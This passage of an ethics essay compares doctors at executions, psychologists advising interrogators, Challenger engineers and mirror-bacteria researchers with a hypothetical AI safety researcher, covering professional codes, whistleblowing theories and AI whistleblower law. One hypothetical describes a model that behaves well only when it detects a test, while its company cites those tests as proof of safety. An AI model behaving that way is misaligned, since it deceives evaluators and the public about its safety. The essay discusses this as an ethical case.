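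The board also worries about its members' other patients and doesn't want anyone to confuse the death chamber with the operating room. Its secretary, Mark Rockoff, gave patients' existing wariness of medical procedures as a further reason for the policy, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *American Board of Anesthesiologists Bars Participation in Executions*. This worry rests on another empirical claim, and the board's commentary offers no evidence for it. The worry would also apply only to a profession that people have to trust while unconscious.

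Doctors can also end up doing more than they agreed to. For *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006), the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed doctors and a nurse who had helped at executions. One doctor had agreed only to watch the heart monitor, but when the technicians could not find a vein, the staff turned to him and he put in the line. By then, refusing would have meant standing by while the technicians kept sticking the man with needles. Although each step reduced the prisoner's pain, the doctor ended up taking part in killing him.

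The case for a single doctor attending a single prisoner's execution is therefore stronger than the medical associations admit. Their rule is easier to defend as a rule for the whole profession, because only a general refusal can stop the state from using the method. It also spares each doctor from arguing with a prison warden about how much to do.

### A task force approves of helping interrogators

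After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Defense Department used what the government called enhanced interrogation techniques. These included forcing prisoners to hold painful positions and keeping them awake, and the CIA also used waterboarding. In November 2004 the *New York Times* described a leaked report in which the International Committee of the Red Cross said psychologists at Guantánamo Bay had helped with coercion “tantamount to torture”. The American Psychological Association appointed a task force, which met for two and a half days in June 2005.

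The American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators. It gave two reasons, both based on beneficence. The first was that psychologists have responsibilities to society, and information from interrogations can protect innocent people. The second was that psychologists are trained to notice when a stressful and ambiguous setting leads people to behave badly, which puts them “in a unique position” to help keep interrogations safe and ethical.

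The task force set out twelve statements. Psychologists were not to engage in, support or train anyone in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and they were to report any they discovered. They were not to use a detainee's medical record in ways that endangered him, or act as both his therapist and his interrogator's adviser. They were to rely on methods that were safe, legal, ethical and effective. If a law conflicted with the ethics code and they could not resolve the conflict, they could follow the law.

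The prohibition on torture is less absolute than it sounds, because government lawyers had recently defined torture very narrowly. In 2002 the Justice Department had advised the CIA that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or something similarly serious. The task force did not say whether psychologists could advise on sleep deprivation or painful positions. Its members could not agree on whether the ethics code should follow international human rights standards or American law.

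The association's ethics code has a principle called Beneficence and Nonmaleficence, which begins by saying that psychologists “take care to do no harm”. The task force also left out that sentence, though it quoted the next one, about safeguarding people's welfare and rights.

The association's board adopted the report as policy in less than a week, in an emergency session. *The ethics of interrogation and the American Psychological Association*, by three critics of the policy (Olson, Soldz and Davis, 2008), describes this speed as unusual for an association that had long taken great care over its ethical policies.

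### The other associations refuse

The psychiatrists' and doctors' associations answered the same question differently from the psychologists in 2006. In May the American Psychiatric Association declared that no psychiatrist should take part directly in interrogating anyone in custody, whether for the military or the police. Direct participation included being in the room, suggesting questions and advising on techniques for a particular detainee. In June the American Medical Association told physicians not to conduct interrogations or take part in them directly. It also barred them from monitoring interrogations with the intention of intervening, which it counted as direct participation and which the psychologists' task force had used to justify psychologists' presence.

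Both associations allowed members to share general knowledge with interrogators but not to work on a particular prisoner. Psychiatrists could teach interrogators about mental illness and the likely effects of particular techniques. Physicians could help develop humane interrogation strategies for general training. The American Medical Association's *AMA Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 9* (2016) still has a section on interrogation, separate from the one on torture.

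After the psychiatrists refused to advise interrogators, the *New York Times* reported in June 2006 that the Pentagon would try to use only psychologists for this work, because their association allowed it. Psychologists took the psychiatrists' place, much as Williams's older chemist would have predicted. A refusal that covers only some of the people who can do a job may mostly change who does it.

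In 2008 members of the association forced a referendum by petition. They voted by 8,792 to 6,157 that psychologists should not work in places that held people outside international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked directly for the detainees or for an independent body protecting human rights. Psychologists could therefore still go inside to protect prisoners, but not as employees of the people holding them. The resolution became the association's policy but not an enforceable part of its ethics code.

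### Whose interests the policy served

In 2014 the journalist James Risen published a book accusing the association of colluding with the government. The association's board hired a law firm to investigate. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people for their *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*.

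Hoffman and colleagues concluded that officials of the association, led by its ethics director, had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the guidelines loose enough to put no real constraint on the department beyond what it had already accepted. The main motive they found was to please the department, which employed many psychologists, paid for much of their research and was about to decide how large a part they would play in intelligence work. The other two were good publicity and the growth of the profession. Hoffman's team found little sign that anyone had tried to work out the right ethical position.

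The association's selection of the task force fits this account. About 70% of the 111 nominees had no military or government ties, but six of the nine voting members came from or worked for the Defense Department. The head of the association's practice division sat in on the meeting and argued the department's side. He was married to the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, and the officials who knew of this conflict of interest neither disclosed nor resolved it.

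One change to the text shows the majority's influence. An early draft said psychologists should not advise on techniques that would cause psychological distress, except for a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence, which was already a large exception. Hoffman and colleagues report that Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist, then handwrote a replacement. In the published version, psychologists are merely "mindful" that a prisoner may have done nothing wrong and may know nothing useful. Michael Wessells, one of the three outside members, argued for specific limits but signed because the ethics director promised a casebook of examples within months. He resigned when it did not appear.

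The investigators also rejected some of the worst charges. They found no evidence that association officials knew an enhanced interrogation programme existed, though the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. They did not find that the CIA had influenced the task force. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* says the association colluded to create policies “designed to permit detainee torture”. That goes further than the investigators' summary, which describes officials as largely indifferent to whether abuse was continuing.

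### The psychologist as safety monitor

Banks and the ethics director told the investigators that psychologists had to be present to keep detainees safe. People with complete control over others tend to treat them more and more harshly unless someone intervenes, which is known as behavioural drift. The military had experience with this from its SERE programme, which trains American soldiers to resist capture and interrogation. Instructors play the captors, and a psychologist watches to make sure they do not go too far.

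Hoffman and colleagues accepted that psychologists might be good at noticing drift. But the task force also expected them to help make interrogations effective. The same psychologist would help the interrogator get information and tell him when to stop, and she would have to work with him again the next day. Because the guidelines named no forbidden techniques, she could not point to a rule when she objected, only to her own opinion that he had gone too far. Hoffman and colleagues called the idea that she could combine the two roles “either naïve or intentionally disingenuous”. They allowed that a confident psychologist might manage it, and concluded that it might or might not work.

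The SERE analogy fails for a related reason. In training, the prisoner is a volunteer who knows roughly what is coming, and nobody expects an attack if he keeps his secrets. A monitor loses nothing by stopping the exercise, but at Guantánamo she might believe that people would die if she stopped the interrogation.

Hoffman and colleagues point out that if psychologists had been at interrogations only for safety, the task force could have limited them to watching. They report that one military member, Michael Gelles, objected that such a limit would have ruled out the advice psychologists routinely give to the police. That may be a fair reason for a wider role, but it implies that psychologists were there for more than the detainee's protection.

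A psychologist's presence might also have made harsh treatment more likely by making prosecution less likely. According to the Justice Department's advice, an interrogator could show, by consulting experts, that he had not meant to cause severe mental pain. The Coalition for Ethical Psychology's *PENS Annulment Background Statement* claims that this happened, and that psychologists gave legal protection to treatment that was otherwise illegal. Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that association officials had this protection in mind, and could not tell whether people in government did. But any arrangement has this weakness if an adviser's approval counts in someone's favour and her silence counts as approval.

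### What the report's critics say

*Banks v. Hoffman* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2023) describes how three retired military psychologists whom Hoffman and colleagues had criticised, including Banks, sued for defamation, saying the report falsely accused them of promoting torture. They argue that they had spent years trying to stop abuse, that the military had already tightened its rules by 2005, and that matching the association's guidelines to military policy did not mean allowing abuse. They cite a military lawyer who testified that Banks had a guard permanently removed for slapping a detainee.

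The dispute is partly about how to read military guidance for psychologists from March 2005. In May 2026 an appeals court in Washington reversed the dismissal of the lawsuit without deciding who was right about the guidance, and the defendants asked the full court to rehear the case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, complained that the judges had asked only whether a juror could read the guidance as contradicting the report. It argued that they should also have asked whether the investigators had chosen one reasonable reading of an ambiguous document, because an honest misreading does not meet the legal standard for defaming public officials.

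Hoffman wrote in *Independent Review Report*, a letter to the association's special committee, that his team of investigators had corrected some mistakes and made other revisions after their report came out, and had listed the changes in an errata sheet.

Some of the main facts do not depend on how the lawsuit ends. The twelve statements are public, and they name no forbidden technique. People mainly dispute why they name none and what the psychologists at the detention sites did. The investigation is weaker evidence about the psychologists' conduct than people often assume, because Hoffman and colleagues studied how an association wrote its policy. They had no power to demand documents from the government and did not measure whether interrogations were milder when a psychologist was there. If the testimony about Banks is accurate, at least one detainee was better off because Banks was there.

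### The ban of 2015

The American Psychological Association's governing council met in Toronto in August 2015, a month after the report came out. Its *COR Action Regarding Interrogations* (2015) told members that the findings were extremely troubling and that the council had voted for a prohibition. Only one member voted against it. The prohibition barred psychologists from conducting, supervising, attending or assisting national security interrogations for military or intelligence agencies, and from advising on conditions of detention that might make such an interrogation easier.

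Unlike the psychiatrists' rule, the ban did not cover ordinary police work. Carll, who described the meeting for fellow psychologists, mentions the constitutional rights that marked the boundary, including the right against self-incrimination and the right to a lawyer. This boundary makes sense if the test is whether anything besides the psychologist protects the prisoner. A suspect in a police station has a lawyer and will eventually see a judge, but a detainee at Guantánamo might have had only the psychologist. That is the best argument for sending a psychologist, and it is also why a compromised one could do so much damage.

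The council also told the association to write to the president, the secretary of defense and the head of the CIA to explain the new policy. By the end of the year, according to the *New York Times*, the military had withdrawn psychologists from interrogation work at Guantánamo. The Pentagon had been able to turn from psychiatrists to psychologists in 2006, but by 2015 it had no third profession with the same standing. The worst practices had ended years earlier, though, so the ban probably prevented much less harm than it would have in 2002.

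### Safety staff at an AI company

Ines's possible job on a company's safety team has something in common with the psychologists' role. She would be looking for dangerous behaviour in a model that her employer wants to sell, alongside colleagues whose goodwill she needs. If the team also has to make the model more reliable for customers, she would be responsible for both safety and effectiveness. The psychologists' experience suggests that, before accepting, she should check that someone other than the people building the model decides what counts as too dangerous, and that the standard is specific enough for her to cite. She should also find out whether she could stop a release or only advise against it, and whether she could tell anyone outside the company if her advice were ignored. A team with none of these safeguards might still do some good, but the company would gain a reputation for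 care whether or not it listened to the team.

Ines could also be drawn in gradually, like the doctor who started with the heart monitor. She might agree to test models and later find that the quickest way to prevent some harm was to help build the next model.

In other respects the comparison is weak. An execution is meant to kill, and a harsh interrogation is meant to cause suffering, but a frontier company does not intend a catastrophe, and if its model turns out to be safe, it may harm nobody. A doctor who refuses to attend an execution avoids taking part in a certain and intended death, while Ines would be avoiding a risk that she might help to reduce. The medical rule is strict partly because every execution harms the prisoner.

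A doctor's care for one prisoner also helps only that prisoner. If Ines found a better way to detect deception in a model, other companies and outside institutes could use it too, provided her employer let her publish it. This is a substantial reason for working inside an AI company, and it never came up in the medical debate because the doctors and psychologists had little to offer that others could use in this way. It could also be a reason against working there, since other companies might use the same work to build more capable models.

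Doctors also have special duties to their patients. The anesthesiologists' board could appeal to a doctor's role as a healer and to the trust of people about to undergo surgery. AI researchers have no patients, and no board can take away their right to practise. So if the safety team's work is wrong, it must be wrong because of what it does to the people the models endanger. Ines cannot object, as the doctors could, that the work is not what her profession is for. Engineers are a closer match, because they have professional codes but usually answer to employers and the public rather than to patients.

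## The Challenger launch: what engineering and computing codes require

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid-fuel booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Each booster came in sections, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly describes inspecting the boosters from a cold launch in January 1985. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left long arcs of blackened grease.

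Ignition pressure bent each joint and opened a gap that the rings had to fill. Thiokol estimated that the second ring was a reliable backup for the first 0.17 seconds but probably could not seal after 0.33 seconds. Cold hardened the rubber and thickened the grease, so the first ring would take longer to seat. If the first ring failed after the second could no longer seal, gas would escape through the joint.

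### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18 °F (−8 °C) at the launch site. The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29 °F the next morning, compared with 53 °F at the previous coldest launch. They had less than an hour to prepare charts for a telephone conference with NASA. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly gives his account of what followed.

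The engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 °F. NASA's managers asked Boisjoly several times to put numbers on the danger. He could not, and told them he had been trying to get more data since October. The engineers' charts also showed that four test motors had fired with O-rings at 47 to 52 °F without gas leaking past them, although workers had packed their joints differently. Larry Mulloy of NASA called the data inconclusive. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

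At that point, Thiokol's refusal was enough to keep the shuttle on the ground. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, then asked for five minutes to discuss the data privately. Jerry Mason, the general manager, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly's colleague Arnie Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease, but the managers answered neither of them. Mason told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four senior executives voted without the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching.

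NASA accepted the recommendation to launch without question and asked for a signed copy of the reasons. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so Kilminster did. Boisjoly wrote in his notebook, "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe." *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission led by William Rogers concluded that a seal in one of the booster joints had failed (*NASA Virtue Ethics*, 2020).

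Boisjoly wrote his account after the disaster, and it shows his anger at the managers. Mason later testified that the engineers had not been unanimous. Boisjoly replied that only he and Thompson had carried on arguing, that two others had said a few sentences, and that the rest had said nothing for or against. Even if the engineers were divided, the managers had a weak case. NASA normally made its contractors prove that it was safe to fly, so inconclusive data should have stopped the launch. But that night NASA expected the engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

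### Refusing, warning and going outside

The people on the call had different duties because they had different powers. Lund, Kilminster and McDonald could withhold the company's approval. McDonald did so, but the company let someone else sign in his place, much as Williams's laboratory would have hired another chemist. Lund's refusal might have mattered more, since his vote as head of engineering was the one Mason needed to change. Boisjoly had no vote and no authority to sign, so he could only refuse to agree.

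He could warn people, and he did until he thought further argument was useless. When the call to NASA resumed, he didn't speak up again. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. Someone who went over the managers' heads would therefore have had something new to tell those officials.

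Nobody at Thiokol went that far. Boisjoly, in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, says all the engineers who spoke out kept to the normal chain of command. Ben Powers, a NASA engineer, explained that once he had told his boss, the decision was his boss's. But Boisjoly also quotes with approval an engineer's 1967 advice to use normal channels first and, when these fail, any others one can find. The launch was about twelve hours away when the call ended. By the standard he later endorsed, Boisjoly could have called someone else, though he would have had to work out in the middle of the night whom to call and why that person should believe him over his own company.

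After the disaster, Boisjoly did go outside the company. According to his account in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, company lawyers advised the engineers to answer the commission's questions with yes or no and to volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald ignored this advice. Boisjoly gave a commission member a packet of his memos, and on 25 February he publicly contradicted Mason's testimony.

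Thiokol continued to tell Boisjoly how important he was to the joint redesign while keeping him away from NASA. On 1 May 1986 a senior executive reproached him for exposing the company's problems in public. The next day the commission learned that Thiokol had given him and McDonald different work, and its chairman was visibly upset. After angry senators intervened, the company restored both men's positions, but Boisjoly thought the change superficial. In July he stopped working there and went on sick leave. He later lived on disability payments of 60% of his salary.

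### What the codes require

Three current codes cover engineers and computing professionals in such a position. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States, the IEEE is a worldwide society that began with electrical engineers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a society for computing professionals. The table sorts the most relevant clauses from the code that NSPE revised in 2019, the code on IEEE's website, and the code that ACM (2018) adopted.

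| Kind of duty | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Engineers "shall not" complete or sign plans that breach engineering standards, and "shall" withdraw if the employer insists | Members "agree" to take on technical tasks only if qualified, or after disclosing their limitations | A system whose risks cannot be reliably predicted needs frequent reassessment, or it "should not" go into use |
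| Warning | Engineers "shall" notify the employer or client if overruled when life or property is in danger | Members "agree" to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public | Members "must" report anything that might result in major risk |
| Going outside | They "shall" also notify any other appropriate authority | No recipient specified | Whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do not act |
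| Doing good more generally | Engineers are "encouraged" to work for their community's safety and health | Members "agree" to improve public understanding of technology | Members "should" contribute to society and are "encouraged" to volunteer |

NSPE's code is the strictest. It uses "shall" for nearly everything and "encouraged" only three times, for community work, public education about engineering, and sustainable development. This looks like Forge's division between rules and ideals, with one important exception. Forge treats preventing harm, which includes warning people about a danger, as an ideal for anyone without a special role, but NSPE makes warning as strict a duty as refusing to sign. This is probably because an engineer who has been overruled may be the only person who both knows about the danger and understands it, which puts her closer to having a special role, as a lifeguard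 does.

If this code had governed Boisjoly, he would have met the first part of the warning clause during the call, since his employer and its client both heard his objections. The code does not define an "appropriate" authority, so it is unclear whether he also had to find someone higher up. The clause on refusing would have done little to stop Kilminster. It covers plans and specifications that breach engineering standards, but he signed a list of reasons for launching. The clause would do even less for Ines, because AI has few settled standards for a model to breach.

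The code also forbids engineers from revealing an employer's information without consent, except when the law or the code itself authorises or requires disclosure. An engineer who reports a danger to an appropriate authority under the code therefore does not break its confidentiality rule.

IEEE's code is a list of commitments that members agree to, and it doesn't use the words "must" or "should". The first commitment is to put the safety, health and welfare of the public above everything else, and another is not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach. Nothing in the code requires members to turn down dangerous work, apart from the clause about qualifications and a general commitment to avoid unlawful conduct. A highly qualified AI researcher could join a pretraining team without breaking the code, as long as she disclosed any dangers she found.

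In *ACM Code of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM with a late draft of the code, the drafters explained why they preferred "should" to "must". Two principles can conflict, and if a member "must" follow both and can't, she breaks the code whatever she does, even if her choice is justified. That draft used "must" three times and "should" 76 times. The adopted code uses "must" four times. Two uses concern obeying rules and accepting responsibility for breaking them, one concerns admitting a lack of expertise, and one concerns reporting major risks.

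So ACM applies its strongest word to a kind of warning and only "should" to its principles of avoiding harm and contributing to human well-being. Its guidance on harm is somewhat firmer, since it obligates people who intentionally build harm into a system to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. In one of ACM's examples, security experts design a worm to destroy the network of a company that knowingly hosts criminal software. ACM thinks this can be justified if the experts limit the damage to innocent customers. Beauchamp and Childress weigh the principles of medical ethics in a similar way.

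The clauses most relevant to Ines are about evaluating systems and accepting assignments. The code calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict what a frontier system will do, her employer should either reassess it often or not deploy it. This rule covers the use of a system and does not forbid training one. The code makes her own ethical judgment the final guide in deciding whether to accept an assignment.

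### What the societies can do to a member

A member who breaks one of these codes risks fairly little compared with an anesthesiologist who attends an execution. Under ACM's enforcement procedures, penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, with suspension and temporary conference bans in between. Before 2018, the code itself mentioned only expulsion. If a case reaches a full hearing before ACM's council, three-quarters of all council members must agree on the penalty.

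IEEE's bylaws (2022) allow it to censure, suspend or expel members, or to remove their membership grade. Its *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for breaching the part of the code on how members treat other people, not the clause on public safety.

NSPE's code specifies no penalty for a breach, but one of its state societies, MSPE, treats a breach as grounds for discipline in its *Operating Procedures* (2021). NSPE's members can face more serious consequences from the state boards that license engineers, which can take away a licence. NCEES's *Investigation Enforcement Guidelines* (2019), written for those boards, cover warning letters, court injunctions and criminal prosecution. But most American engineers in industry have no licence, because many states do not require one for work on a manufacturer's own products.

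None of these bodies could have protected Boisjoly's job. An engineer can cite a code to his manager as a reason for refusing, and the backing of his whole profession may help. But Thiokol's managers were free to ignore such a reason, and they decided what Boisjoly would work on afterwards.

### When is whistleblowing required?

Philosophers disagree about why anyone would have a duty to go outside an organisation at such a price. The best-known account comes from Richard De George's textbook *Business Ethics*, and it rests on preventing serious harm. De George sets five conditions:

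1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, she has tried every other channel inside the company, including the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

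If the first three hold, she may go public. She is required to do so only if the last two hold as well.

Michael Davis criticised this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He argued that people's ordinary duty to prevent harm does not usually demand great sacrifices, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many of them also reveal wrongs that threaten no physical harm, or reveal them too late to prevent any. Most fail to bring about the changes they want.

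Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. She must also justifiably believe that the last two conditions hold. Her chance of success does not matter. Davis's duty is closer to a negative one, since it aims to stop the person from being a party to the wrong, whereas De George's is a positive duty that gives way when helping requires too great a sacrifice or is unlikely to work.

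De George's theory might have permitted Boisjoly to telephone a senior NASA official or a newspaper on the night of 27 January, but it probably did not require him to. The threatened harm was serious enough, and he had told his superiors, though he had not tried the company's board. The fourth condition is harder to meet because, although his photographs and tables were good evidence, NASA's managers had just called the data inconclusive and he could not quantify the risk. He also had little reason to expect a stranger to halt a launch within hours.

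Davis's theory gives a different answer. Kilminster's list of reasons for launching included an "engineering assessment", but Boisjoly points out that the engineers had made no such assessment during the break. NASA would take the list as the view of the people who knew the joints best, and Boisjoly was one of them, so his expertise helped make the recommendation to launch look respectable. If that recommendation was a serious wrong, he would have had a duty to tell NASA that he still disagreed, even if he expected NASA to ignore him.

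Davis himself applied the theory to Boisjoly's testimony. The testimony came too late to save the crew, but Boisjoly had spent hours explaining the joints to managers, who then used what he had taught them to sound knowledgeable before the commission. If he had stayed silent, his work would have helped them mislead it. This fits Boisjoly's own account, in which he says he realised the managers had been using him.

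De George's theory also supports Boisjoly's decision to testify. Boisjoly also says he wanted the whole truth told so that the programme could go forward with the right corrections. NASA intended to fly the shuttle again, so future crews were in danger, and he had memos to prove his case and a commission with the power to act on them. His testimony meets De George's conditions better than a call the night before the launch would have. The two theories agree that he should have testified, but they would disagree if another witness had already told the commission everything. De George would then see much less reason for Boisjoly to risk his career, while Davis would still want him to correct an account that his own work had supported.

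De George and Davis also disagree about bystanders. If a payroll clerk at Thiokol found conclusive proof that the boosters would fail, told everyone she could inside the company, and knew a NASA official who would believe her, De George's theory would require her to call him. Davis's wouldn't, because her payroll work contributes nothing to the wrong. Surely she ought to call, so although Davis is more convincing about people who have taken part, a duty based only on complicity excuses too many people who could easily prevent a disaster.

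Either kind of case could arise at an AI company. Suppose Ines joins the safety team and finds that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and the company then cites her tests as evidence that the model is safe. Davis's theory would require her to correct the record, because her own work is misleading the public. If she instead came across a colleague's results while working on something unrelated, only De George's theory could require her to speak. She would then need documents that persuade outsiders, and these will often be hard to obtain when the danger lies in what a later model might do.

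### What protects an AI researcher who reports a danger

As of late 2026, nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model in the United States. The ACM and IEEE codes bind only people who choose to join those organizations. Companies have begun to publish rules for their models, but no comparable code binds the people who build them. One example of these rules for models is Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, released in September 2026, which prohibits its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown.

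California law gives some of those people limited protection when they report a danger. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, not the kind of proof that De George's fourth condition requires. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who used it informed.

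SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines would probably qualify on the company's safety team but might not on the pretraining team, even if she knew just as much about the danger. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law, but building a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal. SB 53 protects only reports made to certain recipients, such as the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the problem, so someone who goes to a newspaper doesn't get the same protection. It also doesn't require anyone to report, so whether Ines has a duty to do so remains a moral question.

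A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry who report security flaws or dangers to public safety, and would stop companies from making them waive that protection. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

Protection from retaliation would have helped Boisjoly after the disaster, but it would not have stopped the launch, because he had no authority to stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside an AI company has the authority to stop the training or use of a frontier system. They want each company to publish the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that others can check, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to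 stop. They also want a company that has never stopped anything to say so. They add that the pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision should not depend on its going ahead. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a professional interest in the answer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also report that no leading company had described anyone outside it who could stop a system. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but such evaluators can only inspect, warn and publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose an independent supervisor with the power to halt certain steps, such as a training run above a set size or the release of a model above a set level of ability.

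Their example of a working veto is a rocket launch, in which the controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. *Challenger* shows how such a veto can fail. Thiokol recommended against launching, and NASA was ready to accept that, until Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation after pressure from NASA, their customer. An AI company that gave its safety team a veto would need to prevent the executives who wanted the release from overruling the team in a five-minute break. If the team could only advise, Ines would be in Boisjoly's position on the call, with better legal protection but no more power over the decision.

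## Mirror bacteria: researchers who stopped their own line of work together

In December 2024, 38 scientists objected to the creation of mirror bacteria, which some of them had been working towards. They estimated that nobody could make the bacteria for at least another ten years, whereas Roger Boisjoly objected to the *Challenger* launch the evening before it took place.

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule. Existing life cannot evolve into mirror life, because everything would have to reverse at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

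Living things recognise and attack bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might hardly respond to a mirror bacterium, and that most natural enemies of bacteria could not attack it. It could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat, but they thought it could find enough to grow outside a laboratory. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, and although medicines might protect some people, nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

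This forecast extrapolates from experiments on mirror molecules and from general biology, since there is no mirror organism to test. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to do badly against fierce competition from natural organisms. Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, who builds synthetic cells at the University of Minnesota, partly agrees. In *Don't Make Mirror Life*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that if she had to bet, she would bet on ordinary life finding a way to eat mirror bacteria, though she doesn't think anyone should take that bet.

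### How the builders changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes (2026) for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that everybody thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that a team including Adamala won about $4 million in grants in 2019 to pursue mirror life.

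After another team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up until Kevin Esvelt of MIT began studying the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. Glass at first thought the danger could not be real when Relman and a colleague brought him the argument. "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill," he told Ornes.

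One of the first grants Adamala won for her own laboratory was for work on mirror cells. She says she was perhaps trying not to think too hard about the dangers because the applications excited her so much. She changed her mind gradually as she learned what keeps other organisms in check, and found giving up the project "kind of a bummer". She is embarrassed that she did not raise the risks herself. The people best placed to build the organism had been slow to see the danger, but the group later needed their knowledge to judge how feasible it was to build.

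Adamala could have dropped the project quietly, much as Rotblat had left Los Alamos without warning anyone. She thought this would not be enough, because other researchers would still find the idea attractive, and one of them might pursue it without hearing of the danger.

The group recruited specialists by asking them to prove it wrong, and several who could not became co-authors. Adamala remembers nobody who joined, reviewed the evidence and then left because they disagreed. She also says the group may have approached only people it expected to be reasonable, which makes this unanimity less impressive. The group considered frightening the government into banning the work, but decided a ban would fail unless researchers believed in it.

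Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to declare that they would not support such work, and wanted controls on a few of the technologies closest to producing a complete organism. They proposed no new restrictions on medicines made from mirror molecules, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. They also suggested research on detection and countermeasures, none of which would require building the bacteria.

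These scientists hardly had to choose between refusing and helping. They gave up one project, kept their laboratories and used what they knew to assess the risk. Ines might need a frontier company's models for her safety research, but the scientists didn't need a mirror bacterium to write their warning. This advantage has limits, because many of the risks will stay poorly understood unless someone creates mirror life, according to notes from a British government meeting in January 2025 quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*.

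### Two years of agreement

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. Scientists discussed the risks in Paris and Manchester that year and in Singapore in September 2026. Germany's central biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large American funder of science, has said it will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism.

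In July 2026 the United States classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms hazardous new abilities. It prohibits federal funding for such research. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by co-hosts of the Singapore meeting, reports the decision but says there is still no binding global ban and many funding rules do not cover privately funded work.

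The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who published the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The refusal therefore appears to have held, but it has not yet faced a hard test, because nobody could have finished the organism in those two years anyway. That test may come sooner than the group expected. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that an AI model more capable than any at the time could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria.

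### Which research should stop

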